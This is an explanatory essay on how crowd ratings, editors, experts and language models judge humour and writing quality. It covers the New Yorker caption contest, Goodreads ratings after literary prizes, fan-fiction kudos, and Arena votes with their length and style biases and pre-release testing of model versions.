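Hessel and colleagues tested the editors' choices and the crowd's choices separately. They paired each of the editors' finalists with an ordinary caption for the same cartoon, and did the same with captions from the crowd's top five. They matched the captions in each pair for length and punctuation, and removed near-duplicates because one contest about monsters eating New York had received about a hundred versions of "tastes like chicken". Judges then had to pick the better caption in each pair.

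| Judge | Crowd's favourite against an ordinary caption | Editors' finalist against an ordinary caption |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 83.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4, shown five examples | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-3, trained on other contests | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| T5, trained on captions without the cartoons | 59.4% | 64.5% |

The three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, agreed with the crowd far more often than with the editors. They gave only about 300 answers across both columns, but the 19-point gap is too wide to be due to chance.

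Different tastes are only part of the explanation. The way the captions were paired also makes the editors' column harder, even for someone who shares the editors' taste. For contests with ratings, Hessel and colleagues took the ordinary captions from the middle third of the crowd's ranking, so a caption from the crowd's top five always has a much higher rating than its rival, while an editors' finalist may not. For older contests without ratings, a program removed only the quarter of entries that looked worst, so some of the "ordinary" captions may have been very funny.

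The bottom row suggests that the editors choose captions partly for their style, perhaps for how tightly they are phrased. T5 had only the words of the captions and no information about the cartoons, so it could not test whether a joke fitted the picture. It still identified the editors' finalist about as often as the three people did.

Hessel and colleagues warn against treating the editors' selections as the truth about what is funny. They also point out that the crowd's ranking may be statistically more reliable because the crowd vastly outnumbers the editors. Spangher and colleagues instead use the editors' choices as their main label and have a rule against using crowd humour ratings as ground truth.

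### Outside judges and experts

In *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015), Radev, Stent and colleagues studied contests from before the rating system, when the editors had no crowd averages to follow. For 50 cartoons, they compared the finalists with captions picked by simple programs, which selected, for example, the most negative caption or the one most like the other entries. Seven Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair and could choose either caption, both or neither.

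On average, the winning caption received 1.78 more votes than the caption it was paired with, the runner-up 1.54 more and the third-placed caption 0.89 more. The workers therefore preferred the captions that editors had chosen, and ranked the three in the same order as the readers who voted for the winner. But the workers often disagreed with one another, and one caption led by four or more votes in only 37% of all the pairs in the study. Deliberately unfunny captions, taken from two websites devoted to them, did almost exactly as well as the captions they were paired with, which suggests that the programs had chosen weak captions.

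In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five well-known figures from the world of the contest, including cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts, to each choose the funnier caption in 50 pairs. Each pair matched the crowd's first-ranked caption with its 1,000th. On average, the experts chose the crowd's favourite 78% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (77%).

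In a later study, *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), one expert captionist got perfect scores on tests based on editors' finalists but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of similar top-ranked pairs and 40% of pairs from further down the ranking. The paper concludes that experts value originality and craft while crowds prefer accessible jokes. That may be true, but one person's choices are weak evidence for it, especially since Zhou's five experts agreed with the crowd much more often. Someone who follows the contest closely may also have recognised published finalists, which would help explain the perfect scores.

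The gap between expert and ordinary judges was much wider for captions written by AI. Zhang and colleagues asked a former *New Yorker* editor and six crowd-workers to compare sets of captions by Claude 3 Opus with the ten highest-rated human captions. The workers preferred Claude's set 34% of the time, while the editor preferred it 1.6% of the time. He explained that the human captions were better phrased and more concise, "even independent from being funny". Ordinary raters can still mark a wordy caption as funny if it makes them laugh, so crowd ratings may give less weight to phrasing and concision.

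### Models that pick the crowd's favourite

GPT-4's score of 73.3% comes from tests that Hessel and colleagues ran in May 2023. In June 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 Turbo picked the crowd's favourite in 67% of pairs. Their task was harder, though they describe it as the same one. They paired a caption ranked 1–10 with one ranked 1000–1009, which is still in the top sixth of about 6,000 entries. The ordinary captions in Hessel's crowd pairs came from the middle third, roughly ranks 2,000 to 4,000.

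GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose to 77.5% when it compared all ten top captions with all ten lower-ranked ones, since one odd caption matters less in a group of ten. But if its mistakes on different captions were unrelated, combining ten comparisons should have raised accuracy from 67% to about 92%. The shortfall suggests that the model's choices consistently differ from the crowd's in some ways, or that it doesn't make full use of all twenty captions. GPT-4 models also tended to choose whichever group came first, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this.

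A judge that ranks human captions fairly well can still misjudge AI-written ones. In the same group format, GPT-4 Turbo preferred Claude 3 Opus's captions to the human top ten in 54% of contests. People preferred Claude's captions far less often. Sakabe and colleagues found a similar tendency when GPT-4.1 rated Oogiri replies.

Zhou and colleagues claimed expert-level ranking in February 2025. They made three changes to a system based on GPT-4o, which read a description of each cartoon instead of looking at the image:

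- They corrected the descriptions. GPT-4o had written them, and 89 of 379 contained mistakes. In one, it took two snakes, one of them swallowing an animal, for a turtle and a snake. Correcting the descriptions raised accuracy from 70% to 73%.
- They added explanations of each joke by another model, o1-preview, which raised accuracy to 76%. Explanations written by GPT-4o itself lowered it to 71%.
- They trained GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests, labelled with the crowd's preference. Combined with the other changes, this raised accuracy to 82.4% on 100 contests that the model had not seen.

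The table shows results for the pairs Zhang and colleagues used and for a second set in which the ranks are closer together. The untrained models had the same descriptions and explanations.

| Judge | Ranks 1–10 against 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 60.7% | 53.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| o1 | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o trained on crowd preferences | 82.4% | 63.2% |
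| Five experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68.0% |

The trained model did slightly better than the average expert and slightly worse than the best. (A caption in the paper states that it beat the best expert, but the figures and the main text contradict this.) The experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so the 84% figure for their majority vote has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. They also compared captions ranked 1st and 1,000th, which may be a little easier to tell apart than the models' pairs.

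"Expert-level" here means the model agreed with the crowd as often as experts did. The model had learned from thousands of examples of the crowd's choices, while Zhou and colleagues asked the experts only which caption was funnier. An expert who disagreed with the crowd for a good reason was marked wrong. The result is good evidence that fairly little training can teach a model one audience's preferences, but it does not show that the model has an expert's judgement.

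*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult reasoning tests from Google researchers, includes the contest. On the caption task, random guessing scores 10%, GPT-4o 23%, DeepSeek R1 20% and o3-mini 16%. Models that reason at length before answering did far better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and planning, but not at choosing captions.

These scores are much lower than those Zhou and colleagues reported, probably mostly because each question had more options. A 10% chance of guessing right implies ten captions per question, and the model has to prefer the right one to all nine others. If its judgements of the captions follow bell curves, a model that is right on 67% of pairs will be right on about 23% of ten-way questions, which is what GPT-4o scored. By the same calculation, o3-mini's 16% corresponds to 59% on pairs, close to the 60.7% that Zhou and colleagues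 measured. The wrong options may be ranked differently in the two tests, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that neither model was much worse at judging captions than in Zhou and colleagues' test.

*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* reports that o3 and o4-mini, both from 2025, were highly competitive among the existing models it tested. Non-experts scored substantially below the expert on every task. The paper suggests that commercial models may have an advantage because they were trained on more *New Yorker* material. If so, their scores may partly reflect memorisation of famous captions rather than an ability to judge them. Newer models may do better than any of those tested here, but their training data is also more likely to include the contest data, which is public.

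### Why the rank gap sets the difficulty

Every accuracy figure in this research depends on the gap in rank between the captions being compared. The best expert's accuracy fell from 85% to 68% when the ranks changed from 1 and 1,000 to 30 and 300. The captions ranked 30 and 300 are both in the top 5% of entries. Each has hundreds of ratings, so the crowd's averages are quite precise, but they are close together and many people will prefer the lower-ranked caption.

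Even when two captions have very different average ratings, a typical member of the crowd would often disagree with the crowd about which is funnier. The caption from earlier, which 40% of raters find unfunny, 40% somewhat funny and 20% funny, can be compared with one that has a nearly average score of 1.2, which 83% find unfunny, 14% somewhat funny and 3% funny. If each person's reactions to the two captions are unrelated, 53% of people will rate the first higher, 8% will rate the second higher, and the rest will rate them the same. If people who rate them the same pick at random, 72% of all raters will choose the crowd's favourite.

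The caption ranked 1,000th is better than average, so the figure for the standard pairs should be even lower. A model that scores 67% may therefore agree with the crowd about as often as an individual member of the crowd would. To do much better, a judge must either predict the average taste instead of expressing a personal one, or have unusually typical taste. GPT-4o may have learned to predict the average taste from its training, and the experts may have unusually typical taste after years of following the contest.

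Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this estimate. Crowd-workers who saw the cartoon and a standard pair of captions chose the crowd's favourite only 60.8% of the time.

A test with a wide gap checks whether a judge can reject weak captions. For choosing the best of several good captions, the relevant test is the one with a narrow gap, where even the trained model was right only 63% of the time. The 82% figure would greatly overstate how well the model can make that choice.

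### Whose humour the ratings measure

The contest's raters are self-selected rather than recruited to represent the public. They have to know about the rating page, enjoy this kind of cartoon enough to visit it and be willing to read many captions they find unfunny. People who don't like the magazine's humour have little reason to take part, so their opinions hardly affect the average. The editors also narrow the range of captions by rejecting some before the crowd sees them.

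This difference in audience may partly explain the crowd-workers' low agreement with the crowd. The three people in Hessel's study, who knew the project well, and the experts in Zhou's study agreed with the crowd much more often than the workers did. But the workers were strangers doing a paid task, and some may have chosen quickly.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make models imitate the audience by describing its members. The most successful of their nine descriptions was of a white female lawyer in her fifties who had grown up in New York City reading the magazine. Telling GPT-4o to imagine that it was this person raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%, but a three-point gain on 200 pairs could easily be chance. Telling it to imagine that it was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, made no difference. The model evidently could not work out from a short description of a reader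 the preferences it learned from thousands of labelled pairs.

Mankoff also co-wrote the 2015 study by Radev and colleagues and the papers by Hessel, Zhang and Zhou. His involvement gave researchers access to expertise, but it also means much of this research reflects one influential editor's view of the contest.

Hessel and colleagues call the contest "a narrow slice of humor" from a particular language, region, history and culture, and add that raters may favour captions that resemble earlier winners. Some jokes also depend on shared knowledge. In one cartoon from the data, a vendor is selling hot dogs at a pyramid, and the caption reads "Of course it's kosher -- who do you think built this place?" To get the joke, a reader has to know about Jewish dietary rules, all-beef hot dogs and the story of the Israelites in Egypt. A rater who doesn't know these things may mark the caption as unfunny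 because they didn't understand it.

That caption appears in a test prompt in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), a study of training models to make creative associations. The model is told that one of two captions is a winner and has to choose the one that "humans found funnier". *Anamnesis* (2026), which presents a system for simulating survey answers, also describes the labels as showing which caption won the contest. But in the data that Hessel and colleagues built, the preferred caption may be an editors' finalist that lost the final vote, or a crowd favourite that the editors never chose. A model can therefore be marked wrong for agreeing with the crowd on one question and for agreeing with the editors on another.

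## Reader ratings of books and fan fiction

People who rate novels on Goodreads, a social network for readers, have usually chosen the book and spent hours with it, whereas visitors to the caption contest spend a few seconds on each joke. Goodreads users can also rate books they abandoned, however. Readers of fan fiction also choose what they read, and often follow a story for months. Hired raters seldom read whole books, so these scores contain information that researchers can't easily get otherwise. But a book's score depends on who chose to read it.

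### Stars and numbers of ratings

Goodreads users rate books from one to five stars, and the site displays each book's average and number of ratings. *Patterns of Quality* (Jacobsen, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) treats the average as a measure of appreciation and the number of ratings as a measure of popularity. A famous book can score low on both measures. James Joyce's *Ulysses* had 124,536 ratings and an average of 3.75 when Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues looked it up for *Measuring Literary Quality* (2024). Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* had more than 8 million ratings and an average above 4.3.

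An average rating, like a vote total, mixes enjoyment with judgements of quality, as Feldkamp and colleagues point out. Someone who considers *Ulysses* a masterpiece but found it a slog might give it three stars, and someone who enjoyed a forgettable thriller might give the thriller three stars too.

They still consider the ratings valuable because Goodreads has about 90 million users with varied backgrounds and tastes. Paying readers instead would be very expensive. If ten people read each of 9,000 novels, and each reading took eight hours, the study would need 720,000 hours of reading.

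### Ratings compared with prizes, syllabi and canon lists

Feldkamp and colleagues compared 14 possible measures of literary quality across about 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. The collection favours novels that many American libraries hold, so it contains few complete failures. The table shows how Goodreads users rated the novels on some of the lists. The prize lists include finalists as well as winners.

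| Group of novels | Novels | Average rating | Average number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 8,989 | 3.75 | 14,246 |
| By authors in the Norton literary anthologies | 401 | 3.74 | 74,425 |
| Titles in the Penguin Classics series | 77 | 3.76 | 194,615 |
| By authors often assigned in college English courses | 477 | 3.78 | 109,832 |
| By Nobel laureates | 85 | 3.81 | 119,078 |
| National Book Award | 108 | 3.83 | 62,071 |
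| Science fiction awards | 163 | 3.88 | 73,717 |
| Pulitzer Prize | 53 | 3.91 | 135,290 |
| Bestsellers | 139 | 3.94 | 120,454 |
| Goodreads users' "Best Books of the 20th Century" | 44 | 4.04 | 992,226 |
| Romance awards | 54 | 4.09 | 31,595 |

Feldkamp and colleagues conclude that works favoured by experts tend to score lower on Goodreads. Novels by authors who appear in anthologies or on syllabuses do score lower than bestsellers and novels on the prize lists. But they score about the same as the collection as a whole, so readers don't seem to dislike them. These novels also have many more ratings than the average novel.

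The way the researchers counted books may hide some of the experts' judgement. For the anthologies and syllabi, they included every novel in the collection by a listed author, even minor ones that no teacher assigns. For Penguin Classics, they counted the titles in the series, which average 3.76, separately from all novels by its authors, which average 3.72.

The groups also have different readers. Most people who rate a romance novel probably like romance, while many who rate a syllabus novel may have read it because a teacher told them to. Comparing 4.09 with 3.78 therefore means comparing two audiences as well as two sets of books. Feldkamp and colleagues add that Goodreads users are contemporary readers, whose tastes may differ from those of the people who built the canon over decades or centuries.

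The researchers correlated the measures and found two clusters. One contains ratings and numbers of ratings on Goodreads and the audiobook site Audible, along with the number of libraries that hold a book. The other contains the syllabi, the anthologies, Penguin Classics, the Nobel Prize and, to the researchers' surprise, the bestseller list. Most of the other prizes are only weakly related to either cluster.

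Goodreads users also compile lists of classics and of the best books of the twentieth century, and both lists belong more to the canon cluster than to the ratings cluster. So when users name classics, they largely agree with professors and publishers, but don't give those books their highest ratings. The same readers seem able to make both judgements, and which one they give depends on how the question is worded.

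In a Dutch survey described by Feldkamp and colleagues, Corina Koolen and colleagues asked readers to rate separately how enjoyable and how literary a novel was. Readers agreed more in their ratings of how literary it was. Van Dalen-Oskam, in *The Riddle of Literary Quality*, describes a project that collected such judgements from almost 14,000 readers.

### Why ratings fall after a prize

*The Paradox of Publicity* (Kovács and Sharkey, 2014) compared Goodreads reviews of 64 English-language books, pairing each of 32 winners of major literary prizes from 2007 to 2011 with a book that was shortlisted for the same prize in the same year and lost. The book blog Mismatched Bookends (2014) puts the number of reviews at 38,817.

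After the prize announcements, the winning books became more popular but their ratings fell. The losing books' ratings stayed fairly steady over the next two years, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews*. A book's ratings might fall anyway once its keenest fans have read it, but that would also affect the losing book in each pair.

The text of a winning book doesn't change when a jury announces its decision, but its readership does. Suppose 900 people who love quiet literary novels read such a book before the prize and give it an average of 4.2 stars. The prize then brings in 2,100 people who usually read thrillers, and they give it an average of 3.5. The new average is:

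$$\frac{900\times 4.2+2100\times 3.5}{3000}=3.71$$

The book has lost half a star, although none of the original readers changed their minds.

Kovács and Sharkey tested this explanation by predicting how each book's readers would rate it. Before the prize announcement, the predicted ratings for future winners and losers were equivalent. Afterwards, the predictions for winners were lower, Science 2.0 reports. Sharkey calls this direct evidence that prizes attract readers who would not normally choose or like that type of book.

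Prizes might also lower ratings by raising expectations, or because some people enjoy marking down a book that everyone is talking about. Sharkey says, in an account by her business school, Chicago Booth, that the negative effect of winning disappears once the model adjusts for both readers' tastes and the rise in popularity. This suggests that raised expectations have little separate effect. But the change in readers may not explain the whole drop, because the adjustment for popularity could also capture a dislike of popular books.

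The prizes in the study were for literary fiction. A genre prize may have a weaker effect because its winners are more likely to reach people who already read that genre. The later study *Negative Positivity* extends the comparison to more commercial and genre-specific prizes.

The fall in ratings doesn't contradict the table, where books listed for prizes score above the average for the collection. A winner's rating can start well above average, fall somewhat and still be above average. The table also combines winners with finalists, so it can't show how winning affects ratings.

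Later raters on Goodreads may have different tastes from earlier ones, whereas those in the caption contest come from much the same crowd. More Goodreads ratings can therefore move the average further from what the book's intended readers thought. Ratings from before the prize might better measure how well a literary novel works for people who like literary novels. The later ratings are a better guide to how a general reader would like it.

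*Are some books better than others?* (2025) describes two ways to interpret a book's average rating. On one view, each rating is a noisy measurement of the book's quality, so more ratings bring the average closer to the truth. On the other, a rating can be perfectly accurate for one reader but a poor guide to what anyone else will think. The paper notes that how much each view applies to books is still unknown. In earlier research, people's ratings of paintings, architecture and textiles depended more on individual taste than their ratings of faces and natural scenes did. If books resemble the first group, an average rating partly describes the audience.

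### Kudos, hits and bookmarks

Fan fiction is stories that fans write about existing characters or worlds, such as a new adventure for Harry Potter. Writers publish it free online. Archive of Our Own, one of the main sites, hosts more than 15 million works, according to Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan's *Beyond Style*. A fandom is the community around one source, such as *Star Wars*.

Each time someone opens a story on the site, its hit count rises. Readers can also comment on the story, bookmark it or give it "kudos", which are similar to a "like". Each reader can give kudos only once per story, and the site has no dislike button.

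Because there is no negative button, researchers can't tell dislike from indifference. A reader who hates a story, one who closes it after a paragraph, and one who enjoys it but doesn't bother to press the kudos button all add a hit and no kudos.

Researchers often divide kudos by hits to correct for popularity. Among 8,986 stories that Jacobsen and colleagues collected from the *Harry Potter*, *Percy Jackson* and *The Lord of the Rings* fandoms, the median story had about 5.5 kudos per 100 hits, and a story needed about 8.3 to be in the top quarter.

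The ratio of kudos to hits still doesn't measure the share of readers who liked a story, because one person can add many hits. Suppose 100 people read a one-chapter story and 10 give it kudos, which is 10 kudos per 100 hits. If another 100 people return for each chapter of a ten-chapter serial and 10 give it kudos, the serial gets only 1 per 100 hits, although the same share of readers liked it. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan warn that the ratio also undervalues sexually explicit stories, because readers use them differently from stories for general audiences.

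Other studies use simpler measures. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan describe two studies of *Harry Potter* fan fiction and one of stories based on the television series *Supernatural*. One counts a story as successful if it has more reviews than the average for its length, another if it has more than six reviews, and the third uses a threshold of ten likes. None of the three adjusts for the extra time older stories have had to collect reviews and likes. The results are also hard to compare because the definitions of success differ.

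Unlike commercial books, fan fiction is free, has little or no advertising and doesn't need a publisher's approval. Price and marketing therefore can't explain why one story gets a better response from readers than another, although fame within the fandom still might.

### Reviews that encourage the writer

Many readers of fan fiction also write it, and they use reviews to help other writers as well as to judge stories. Campbell, Aragon and colleagues (2015), in *Thousands of Positive Reviews*, call this "distributed mentoring". In infoDOCKET's *What I Learned From Studying Billions of Words of Online Fan Fiction* (2019), Cecilia Aragon's research group explained that writers got small amounts of feedback from many readers. The group had expected to find experienced writers paired with beginners. Most comments were too slight to count as mentoring on their own, but reviewers built on one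 another's comments, and together these gave writers an overall view of their work.

*More Than Peer Production* is based on nine months of observation in fan-fiction communities, interviews and an analysis of 4,500 reviews. *Reviews Matter* (2018) reports that 35.1% of those reviews were shallow and positive, telling the writer only that the reader loved the story, while another 46.6% addressed particular aspects of the story. Specific reviews are often praise too, and *Mentorship Network Structure* distinguishes reviews that constructively criticise part of a story from those that praise it.

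This feedback may well improve people's writing. *Reviews Matter* found that it predicts how varied a writer's vocabulary is. But the number of reviews is a poor measure of quality. A beginner who receives twenty encouraging reviews may have written a weaker story than someone who receives five, and readers who disliked either story may have kept quiet out of kindness. These reviews came from Fanfiction.net, so the percentages may not apply to comments or kudos on Archive of Our Own. If readers there have similar habits, they will give some kudos to thank or encourage a writer.

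### Familiar stories attract more readers

Jing, DeDeo and colleagues (2019), in *Sameness Entices, but Novelty Enchants in Fanfiction Online*, tested whether readers prefer familiar stories or new ones. They downloaded 671,908 stories from 23 fandoms on Archive of Our Own in 2016. They revised the paper in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025.

They measured each story's novelty in three steps:

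1. A program called a topic model looked for words that tend to occur together in the fandom's stories from the previous six months, and sorted them into 100 topics.
2. It described every story as a mixture of these topics, and the researchers averaged the mixtures to get the fandom's typical story.
3. They calculated how far each new story's mixture was from the typical one.

The formula for the third step is:

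$$s=\tfrac12 D(c\,\|\,v)+\tfrac12 D(f\,\|\,v),\qquad v=\tfrac12(f+c)$$

Here $f$ is the new story's mixture, $c$ is the typical mixture and $v$ is halfway between them. $D$ measures how much one mixture differs from another. A story that exactly matches the typical mixture scores zero.

One of the stories with the highest novelty scores in the Marvel fandom consists of the sentence "I am Groot" 437 times. It is told from the point of view of Groot, a character who says little else. The score identifies unusual stories, but it doesn't show whether they are good. It also doesn't account for the order of words and events, so it would miss an original plot built from ordinary topics.

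Stories that were more novel generally got fewer hits, kudos, comments and bookmarks. After adjusting for factors such as fandom, number of chapters and popular romantic pairings, Jing and colleagues found that an increase of 0.1 in the novelty score was associated with about 11.8% fewer kudos. The decline was not completely steady, and the most novel stories did somewhat better than the trend predicts.

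The most novel quarter of stories, however, had more kudos per hit than the least novel quarter. In a model that allowed for a curved relationship, moderately novel stories had the highest ratio. Jing and colleagues conclude that familiarity attracts readers, while novelty increases enjoyment up to a point. When they measured novelty by word frequencies instead of topics, the most novel stories no longer had a higher ratio.

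Some of the link between novelty and kudos per hit comes from the length of serials. The two had a correlation of 0.33, but stories with more chapters had much lower kudos per hit (a correlation of −0.52) and were less novel (−0.28). These figures imply that the correlation between novelty and kudos per hit falls to about 0.22 among stories with the same number of chapters. The adjusted models also show a small positive effect.

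The rest may reflect who opens unusual stories. Suppose 1,000 fans see a conventional romance and an experimental story in the listings. All of them open the romance, and they leave 60 kudos. The experimental story's summary puts off everyone except 100 people who like experiments, and they leave 10 kudos. The experimental story has the higher ratio, 10 kudos per 100 hits against 6. If the other 900 fans had also opened it and left only 5 more kudos, its ratio would have been 1.5. The story pleased a larger share of the people who opened it, but its higher ratio doesn't show that fans in general would enjoy it more.

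An odd summary keeps away people who are less likely to enjoy a story, whereas a prize attracts such people to a book. A fair test of whether novelty increases enjoyment would assign familiar and unusual stories to readers at random, but then the readers would not have chosen what they read.

### Difficult prose in novels and fan fiction

Jacobsen and colleagues asked whether the same features of a text correlate with success in published novels and in fan fiction. They compared a collection of fan fiction with the novels that Feldkamp and colleagues used. The features included difficulty, measured by a formula based on uncommon words and sentence length, and how predictable the story's emotional ups and downs were. The table shows the correlations.

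| Measure of success | Harder prose | More predictable emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Novels: number of Goodreads ratings | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Novels: average Goodreads rating | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| Fan fiction: hits | −0.24 | 0.09 |
| Fan fiction: kudos per hit | 0.18 | −0.12 |

Harder texts are less popular in both collections. They also get lower ratings on Goodreads, but more kudos per hit in fan fiction. These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.18 means that the harder of two random stories gets more kudos per hit about 56% of the time.

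The researchers note that novels in the literary canon also have harder prose than other novels, and suggest that kudos per hit may resemble expert judgement more than Goodreads stars do. But there are simpler explanations. The correlations don't adjust for the number of chapters, so a serial with easy prose could have a low ratio of kudos to hits just because its readers keep coming back. "Harder" also means something different in the two collections. Fan fiction was harder than the novels on average, and the researchers found that very long run-on sentences partly explained the highest difficulty scores.

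Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan recommend studying readers' comments to learn what they liked about a story. Comments could show whether readers admired difficult prose or enjoyed a story despite it, though a community that encourages its writers may leave few comments about what didn't work.

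## Public voting on AI-written text, and where expert readers disagree

On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website for comparing AI models, people vote on writing they have just requested. A visitor might ask for a limerick about a dentist, read two versions by unnamed models and pick one. Unlike someone who rates a novel, the visitor didn't choose the text and has no favourite author to support. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes, and it publishes a separate ranking for creative writing.

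### From a request to a rating

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the visitor has voted, and it ignores votes from people who could already see the names. The visitor who wrote the prompt judges the replies, so there are no earlier votes to copy.

Arena doesn't tell visitors what to look for, so one may pick the limerick that made her laugh and another the one that scans. The visitors are also self-selected. Arena describes them as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users.

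The site combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, but here each model gets a rating instead of each text. On the customary scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

If model A has a rating of 1,500 and model B has 1,400, A should win about 64% of votes between them.

Arena selects creative writing prompts before ranking models on them. Its checklist, published in *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, covers originality, emotional or artistic expression, unique perspectives and writing that goes beyond factual reporting. A request for a thank-you email does not qualify, but a request for a humorously sarcastic one does. The category also includes jokes, explanations of memes and philosophical questions.

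Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, applies the checklist to each prompt. Arena tested it against labels from another model, GPT-4o-mini, and reported 96.1% accuracy. That figure is high mainly because most prompts are clearly not creative. The other reported figures imply that GPT-4o-mini labelled about 75 of every 1,000 prompts as creative. Llama found 73 of them but also included about 36 others, so by GPT-4o-mini's labels a third of the prompts in the category did not belong there. Arena's changelog records a stricter rule for coding prompts in October 2025, but no change to the creative-writing classifier between August 2025 and October 2026.

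Arena also found that its rankings were fairly similar across different kinds of prompt, though the creative writing ranking differed more from the technical rankings than those did from one another. The overall similarity may arise because better models are better at most things, and also because voters reward the same general qualities, such as a confident tone, whatever they asked for.

### The ranking in late 2026

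On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing with a rating of 1,525, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,521. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon both had 1,518. Anthropic and Google made 14 of the top 15 models, and Meta made the other. The ranking covered 425 models and about 1.5 million votes.

These gaps are small. With a 4-point lead, Claude Fable 5.2 should beat Gemini 4 Argon in 50.6% of votes. Even the fifteenth-placed model, rated 1,482, should win 44% of votes against the leader.

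The November ranking shows no margins of error, but Arena's earlier ranking of 3 March 2026 does. Its top model had a rating of 1,487, give or take 18 points, from 1,144 votes. Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could hold, given the uncertainty in all the ratings. The top model's spread ran from first to eighth, and the ninth-placed model's from first to twenty-ninth.

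The score of the November leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was probably about as uncertain. The model does not appear in the changelog up to 26 October, so it had been on the public ranking for less than a month. If its margin of error was around 18 points, the order of the top four is close to meaningless.

The average can also hide large differences between voters. Researchers calculated separate rankings for 115 active users, and these differed sharply from the overall ranking. The analysis covered prompts in general, but there is little reason to expect voters to agree more about poems.

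### Length, formatting and tone

Longer replies tend to win. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, measured this by adding terms for style to the rating formula. For length, the term is the difference between the two replies divided by their total:

$$z=\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

The difference in length between two replies, divided by their combined length, is 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20. The site then uses all the votes to estimate how much a longer reply helps a model win, and removes that effect from the ratings.

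Suppose model A always writes 900-word stories and model B always writes 300-word ones, and voters prefer A's stories 62% of the time. The ordinary rating formula puts A 85 points ahead. If votes between other models show that stories three times as long win 62% of the time, the formula corrected for length gives A and B the same rating.

Li and colleagues also corrected for headings, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. When they first published the correction in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Arena still uses this method, which it calls style control.

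The correction is less convincing for fiction than for factual answers because, like LitBench's length balancing, it may remove a real advantage of longer stories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may go along with better content, and that their analysis is observational, as they did not randomly assign longer and shorter replies to voters. Arena stopped applying the correction by default to its search ranking in August 2025, after noticing that style affected those votes differently. Length could well affect votes for stories differently too.

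Style control also leaves out most of what a novelist would call style. It counts headings and bullet points, which seldom appear in short stories, but it does not count clichés or detect when every paragraph ends on an aphorism.

Tone may also affect votes. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) reports that voters preferred Meta's Llama 3 to other leading models on open-ended writing and creative prompts, but not on mathematics and coding. Its replies were friendlier and more conversational than its rivals', and these traits appeared more often in the comparisons it won. That does not prove that friendliness won the votes, since Llama 3 may have been friendliest on the prompts it handled best. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the correction to emojis and emotional tone. They warn that a positive tone may accompany better answers, so correcting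 for it could also remove some credit for real quality.

*From Lists to Emojis* likewise finds that preference judgements favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that models can climb rankings such as Arena's by using them. One possible remedy is to ask judges to rate each quality separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) tried this after finding that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Separate ratings improved language models' judgements, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd-workers' judgements. Giving Arena's visitors a list of criteria might therefore change little.

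Since March 2026, Arena has turned some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), votes from these chats favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to the formula to correct for both biases. Earlier, in September 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

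### Testing many versions before release

A company can improve its rating by privately testing several versions of a model on the site and releasing only the voters' favourite. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice at Meta, Google and Amazon in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In their simulation, testing ten versions and keeping the best added about 100 points to the rating. The paper's corresponding authors work at Cohere, which has models in the ranking, so they have an interest in the outcome.

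A gain like this can come from luck or from real differences between the versions. If ten equally good versions each got about 1,000 votes, with a margin of error of 18 points, the highest-rated one would score about 14 points too high on average by chance. A gain of 100 points would therefore have to come mostly from versions that voters prefer.

Collecting new votes after the release removes the points a version gained by luck, because the luck will not repeat. It does not remove the advantage a company gained by finding the version that best suits Arena's voters, so a company that tested ten versions will still rank higher than an equally capable rival that tested one. But if the company releases the winning version, its users do get the model that voters preferred.

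The blogger Simon Willison recounts that the version of Meta's Llama 4 that topped Arena's ranking in 2025 was not the version Meta released to the public. He describes Arena's response as a "pseudo-apology".

Arena defends pre-release testing in its FAQ, arguing that AI companies already try many variations privately and that testing them on Arena lets the public influence which ones go forward. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several unreleased versions under code names. Arena shares the results privately with the company, which can withdraw a version before the test is complete. Since September 2025, the site has marked scores that depend on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that shows a model on the site shortly before launch must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

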